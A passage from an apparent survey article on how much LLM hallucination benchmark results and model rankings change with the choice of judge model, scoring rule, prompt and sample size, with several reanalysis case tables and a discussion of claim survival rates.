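*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) comes closest to showing how much results vary with analysts' choices. Many teams worked on the same hallucination data, but they were competing to build the best detector of hallucinations in models that read images, so their results reflect differences in skill as well as in defensible choices. The organisers resampled the test data 25,000 times and found that systems with neighbouring ranks often changed places. They warned against reading much into small differences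 in rank.

The remaining evidence comes from researchers who changed one or two choices and compared the results.

### Unclear answers on TruthfulQA

A 2026 preprint, *The Scoring Problem in Multi-Model LLM Benchmarks*, comes closest to a multiverse analysis. It applies two judges and three scoring rules to five models' answers to 790 TruthfulQA questions, 3,950 responses in all. The scoring rules differ in how they treat abstentions, policy refusals (where the model declines because of its developer's rules) and unclear answers (where the judge reached no definite verdict).

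The overall hallucination rate ran from 8.9% to 31.3%, depending on the rule. One judge found 22.4% of the responses unclear, which equals the difference between those two rates, so the lowest rate apparently includes none of the unclear responses as hallucinations and the highest includes them all. Leaving them out of the calculation would give 11.5%.

These options are not equally good. Three people read 100 of the unclear answers and found that 77% were hallucinations the judge had missed. Applied to all the unclear answers, that share gives an overall rate of

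8.9 + 0.77 × 22.4 ≈ 26.1%

Counting every unclear answer as a hallucination therefore overestimates the hallucination rate by about 5 points, while counting none underestimates it by 17. The preprint calls 26.1% the ground-truth rate, which is too strong, because the sample of 100 adds a margin of error of about 2 points. The check also covered only unclear answers, so it couldn't reveal mistakes in the judge's definite verdicts.

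Across the six specifications, GPT-4o's hallucination rate ranged from 7.2% to 27.8% and Llama 70B's from 9.8% to 43.8%. These ranges overlap heavily, but a fair comparison scores both models under the same specification. If both lowest rates come from one specification and both highest from another, GPT-4o's rate is lower by 2.6 points (margin of error 2.7) under the first and by 16.0 points (margin of error 4.7) under the second. The claim that GPT-4o hallucinates less would then be narrowly inconclusive under the first and clearly survive under the second.

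The lead grows because the judge found 34% of Llama 70B's answers unclear, compared with 12.5% of Claude Sonnet's, so a rule that ignores unclear answers favours Llama. If 77% of the unclear answers were hallucinations for every model, GPT-4o's rate would be about 23% and Llama's about 36%. That percentage may differ between models, but 100 answers across five models are too few to tell whether it does.

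The choice of judge also mattered. A second judge, a Claude model, rated only 13.7% of the responses unclear. The preprint reports that the ranking changed five times across the six specifications, but not how many pairs of models swapped places or whether the gaps between them exceeded their margins of error. Five models form ten pairs, so a full analysis would classify 60 comparisons across the six specifications.

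### One comparison, five judges

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to coach dental hygiene students. Both models responded to the same 200 scenarios. Five judges flagged any response that contained an invented or unsupported claim, including patient details missing from the scenario. The judges had no reference answer for this task.

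| Judge | Qwen responses flagged | Granite responses flagged | Difference (95% interval) | Claim that Granite hallucinates less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 39.0% | 21.5% | 17.5 points (9.0 to 26.5) | Survives |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.0% | 15.5% | 3.5 (−4.0 to 11.0) | Inconclusive |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.0% | 17.0% | 3.0 (−4.5 to 10.5) | Inconclusive |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14.0% | 11.5% | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | Inconclusive |
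| Granite-4.2-30B | 4.5% | 3.5% | 1.0 (−3.0 to 5.0) | Inconclusive |

The survival share is 1 in 5, and no result reverses. All five judges flagged the Qwen model more often, including the one from Qwen's own family. Their agreement is weaker evidence than five separate experiments, because they read the same 400 responses.

The four inconclusive results probably reflect the amount of data more than the models. With 200 responses per model and flag rates near 18%, the margin of error on the difference between two models is about 7.5 points. An evaluator would need roughly 1,300 responses per model for a 3-point difference to exceed the margin of error.

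The claim survives only under GPT-6.1 Sol, the judge that disagreed most with the others. It flagged 39 responses that no other judge flagged, 29 by the Qwen model and 10 by the Granite model. Without those flags, the gap it found between the two models would shrink from 17.5 points to 8.0, with a margin of 7.9. Nobody knows whether it caught real hallucinations that the others missed or flagged too much, because no dental hygiene expert has graded the responses.

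Eleven of the Qwen model's responses ran on until they hit the length limit, mostly with repeated or irrelevant text. Excluding them leaves GPT-6.1 Sol's gap at 16.1 points, with an interval from 6.1 to 24.8. (A summary table in the paper lists no significant gap after this exclusion, which conflicts with the interval.)

DeShong and colleagues used a stricter rule than the survival formula. They accepted a difference only if two of the local judges and at least one of the two commercial judges found it significant in the same direction, and no judge found the opposite. The hallucination result does not meet this rule. They had already dropped the Granite judge from the deciding group because it ranked the responses very differently from the commercial judges. Granite had also failed to flag 79 responses that at least two other judges flagged.

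### Fifteen expected orderings

A larger test measured the general quality of answers, not hallucination. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) stored ten models' answers to three widely used benchmarks and had each of four judges grade them ten times at temperature zero. He then checked 15 expected orderings, for example that Gemini 2.5 Pro would beat the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Seven came from how companies position their own models, two from newer models replacing older ones, four from public leaderboards and two from his own expectations. He called most of them published claims in the first version of the paper but calls them all expected orderings in the revised version, which is more accurate because none was a result reported on these benchmarks.

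With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, 12 of the 15 expected orderings held in all ten runs. The other three judges were Claude models. Across all four judges, only 8 orderings held in every run. For the other seven, the table shows how many of each judge's ten runs matched the expectation. One judge did not finish AlpacaEval.

| Expected ordering | Benchmark | Gemini judge | Haiku 4.5 judge | Sonnet 4.5 judge | Sonnet 4.6 judge |
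|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 above Claude Haiku 4.5 | Arena-Hard | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick above Llama 3.3 70B | AlpacaEval | 6 | 10 | 10 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash above Flash-Lite | AlpacaEval | 10 | 0 | 9 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 above Claude Opus 4.1 | Arena-Hard | 10 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B | Arena-Hard | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B above Qwen3-Next-80B | AlpacaEval | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
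| Claude Opus 4.5 above Qwen3-235B | AlpacaEval | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

In the top two rows, every judge favoured the expected model in most runs, but one judge occasionally reversed the order. If the expected model only has to win most of each judge's runs, both rows count as holding and the total rises to 10 of 15.

In the next three rows, the judges disagreed about the winner. Only the Gemini judge ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B, possibly because it favoured its own answers. But about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers were cut off at a length limit, and the judges may have penalised these answers differently. Ayyagari does not separate the two explanations.

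The last two orderings were his own expectations, and every judge with data contradicted them. The smaller Qwen model stayed ahead even after he adjusted for answer length. The result for Claude Opus 4.5 is less certain, because its answers were on average 43% shorter than Qwen's. When he compared only answers close in length to the baseline model's, two of the three judges preferred Opus.

Counting each judge separately gives 54 tests of the 15 orderings, with ten runs per test. The expected order held in every run of 38 tests (70%), reversed in every run of 10 tests, and varied between runs in the other 6. Six of the 10 tests that reversed in every run come from the two orderings that no judge supported.

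These results don't come from the survival formula, which requires an interval that excludes zero. A model can win all ten runs by a tiny margin on a fixed set of questions, but its rival might win on another 500. When Ayyagari resampled the Arena-Hard prompts and the judges' runs, six or seven of the nine neighbouring pairs in each judge's ranking were too close to separate. Most of that uncertainty came from the choice of prompts, so five to seven pairs would have remained unresolved even with a perfectly repeatable judge. Some of the eight orderings that held might therefore be inconclusive under the formula.

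The scoring rule can also matter on these leaderboards. With the benchmark's default judge instructions, GPT-4.1 mini scored above 50% against o3-mini in all three of Yorke's October 2026 runs. In a May run with the same instructions, it scored 48.0% (90% interval 46.3% to 50.3%) under Arena-Hard's own scoring method, which adjusts for the style of the answers.

### Rankings that held

Other reanalyses left the leading models in place. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared a hallucination ranking based on fixed questions with one based on newly generated questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude 4.5 and GPT-4o kept the top four places. Most of the other models moved. The average change across the whole ranking was 3.5 places, and the largest was 9. This fits the pattern in MÖVE, the German public-sector benchmark, where most changes were in the middle of the table. Both *SSP-Bench* rankings count an abstention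 as a success, so they don't test whether the order would hold if abstentions earned no credit.

*PVFH-Bench* (2026) tested ten models that read images, and its developers used Qwen models both to build the benchmark and to grade the responses. Qwen3.5-Plus came first, which raised the suspicion of favouritism. The developers then regraded all the responses with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and Qwen3.5-Plus stayed first with 86.1% accuracy, a loss of 0.8 points. Seed-2.0-Lite lost 4.6 points. It often corrected a false assumption in the question but then answered about a different object, or about where the missing object would have been, and GPT-5.4 mini graded these mixed responses more strictly. The regrading is good evidence against a bias in the judge, but it doesn't test whether questions built with Qwen models suit Qwen models.

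Changing the scoring rule is unlikely to reverse a very large difference between models. *Score Calculation*, from the German infection research centre Helmholtz HZI, describes a test of 57 models on 200 invented species names. The best models gave moderate or extensive made-up descriptions for at most 0.5% of the names, while the weakest did so for about 65%. Counting limited answers as partial hallucinations widens the overall range to between 0.5% and 92%. A claim that one of the best models hallucinates less than the weakest would very likely survive this change, but few advertisements compare models that far apart.

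### The cases together

The table applies the survival formula to the comparisons that have enough data. "Weak" marks a reversal whose interval includes zero.

| Claim: the first model hallucinates less | Choices varied | Specifications | Survived | Inconclusive | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.1-8B than Qwen3-8B (dental coaching) | Judge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4o than Llama 70B (TruthfulQA) | Counting all or none of the unclear answers | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
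| Three pairs of models (Vectara's three-way test) | Judge | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 (weak) |
| Llama 2 13B than Mistral 7B (HalluLens) | 2 judges, 2 error rates | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 (weak) |
| GPT-5 mini than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (PopQA) | 3 prompts, 2 error rates | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 than Claude Opus 4.5 (HalluHard) | Web search | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku than Claude 4.1 Opus (AA-Omniscience) | 3 error rates | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
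| Gemini 4 Carbon than Claude Opus 5.5 (AA-Omniscience) | 3 error rates | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon than Gemini 4 Argon (AA-Omniscience) | 3 error rates | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Vectara's leaderboard) | Documents, prompt and treatment of refusals | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| InternVL2.5-78B than InternVL2.5-26B (POPE) | Old or corrected labels | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

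For HalluHard, both gaps exceed their margins of error even if the claims in each conversation are assumed to be either all right or all wrong. The two rankings in *SSP-Bench* and *PVFH-Bench* are omitted because they have no intervals, and Ayyagari's orderings because they concern general quality rather than hallucination.

When only the judge changed, in the dental coaching comparison and Vectara's three-way test, 6 of the 14 results survived, 7 were inconclusive and 1 was weakly reversed. The clear reversals came with a different prompt, error rate, set of documents or access to the web, except in the comparison of Carbon with Argon, where the headline was wrong under every error rate. This pattern may not generalise, because a new judge consistently reversed some orderings in Ayyagari's results. His judges assessed overall quality, which depends more on taste than judging whether a claim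 is false does.

If changing the prompt or web search access reverses which model hallucinates less, that disproves a general claim about the models, but not a claim limited to the original test setting.

### Comparison with human analysts

In the reanalysis of 100 social science claims by Aczel and colleagues, 74% of individual reanalyses agreed with the original paper and 2% found the opposite effect. In the benchmark table, 19 of 41 cases (46%) survived and 9 (22%) clearly reversed. These rates aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that claims about hallucination are ten times as likely to be backwards. The human analysts mostly worked with fixed data, while a new prompt or a search tool produces new answers. The social science claims also came from published papers that reported a significant result in a stated direction, whereas several of the model comparisons had no published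 claim behind them.

All the judges agreed with 8 of Ayyagari's 15 orderings (53%), while all the human analysts agreed with 34% of the social science claims. But unanimity was easier to reach in Ayyagari's study. He had three or four judges for each ordering, whereas Aczel and colleagues had at least five analysts for each claim. He also didn't require a significant difference, and some of his orderings compare a company's flagship model with its cheapest.

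Human analysts who disagreed with a paper usually found too little evidence for its claim. Changing only the judge of a hallucination test led to much the same result.

### Why there is no single survival rate

The 46% would be very different if researchers had studied other models. Researchers have a reason to publish a reanalysis when it overturns a finding, while benchmark developers have a reason to publish a check when it supports their ranking. These incentives work in opposite directions, and the collection is too small to tell which is stronger.

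The specifications are also unevenly divided among the tests. Vectara's test supplies nine of the 41 only because its team had three judges, and HalluHard supplies two only because its team ran two models with and without search. Counting pairs of models instead of specifications gives a different result. The claim survives every specification for only three of the 13 pairs in the table, or 23%.

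Above all, survival depends on how far apart the models are. Vectara's three-way test shows this well, because the documents, the judges and the number of responses were the same for every pair. The cells give the first model's lead in percentage points and its margin of error:

| Claim: the first model hallucinates less | Judge: o3-mini | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
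| Gemini 2.0 Flash than Llama 4 Maverick | 10.4 ± 4.4 | 8.0 ± 3.7 | 7.6 ± 4.7 |
| o3-mini than Llama 4 Maverick | 8.0 ± 4.5 | 8.4 ± 3.6 | 3.1 ± 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash than o3-mini | 2.3 ± 3.9 | −0.4 ± 2.9 | 4.5 ± 4.5 |

The claim survives under all three judges for the pair in the top row, two for the next pair and none for the last. The 4.5-point lead falls short of its margin by a few thousandths of a point. An author could honestly report a survival share of 100%, 67% or 0% from the same experiment by choosing which pair to write about.

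A simple calculation shows how much a claim's chance of surviving reanalysis depends on the size of the gap between two models. Suppose that the measured gap varies across specifications in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that each result has a margin of error of 3 points. A true gap of 2 points would keep its direction in 75% of specifications but exceed the margin of error in only 37%. A true gap of 10 points would exceed it in 99%.

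More data would also change the survival rate. With enough scenarios, the four inconclusive verdicts on the dental coaching models would change to "survived" or "reversed", even with the same models and judges. Estimating a survival rate for hallucination claims in general would require a random sample of published claims, the same list of specifications for each, and enough questions to detect the claimed differences.
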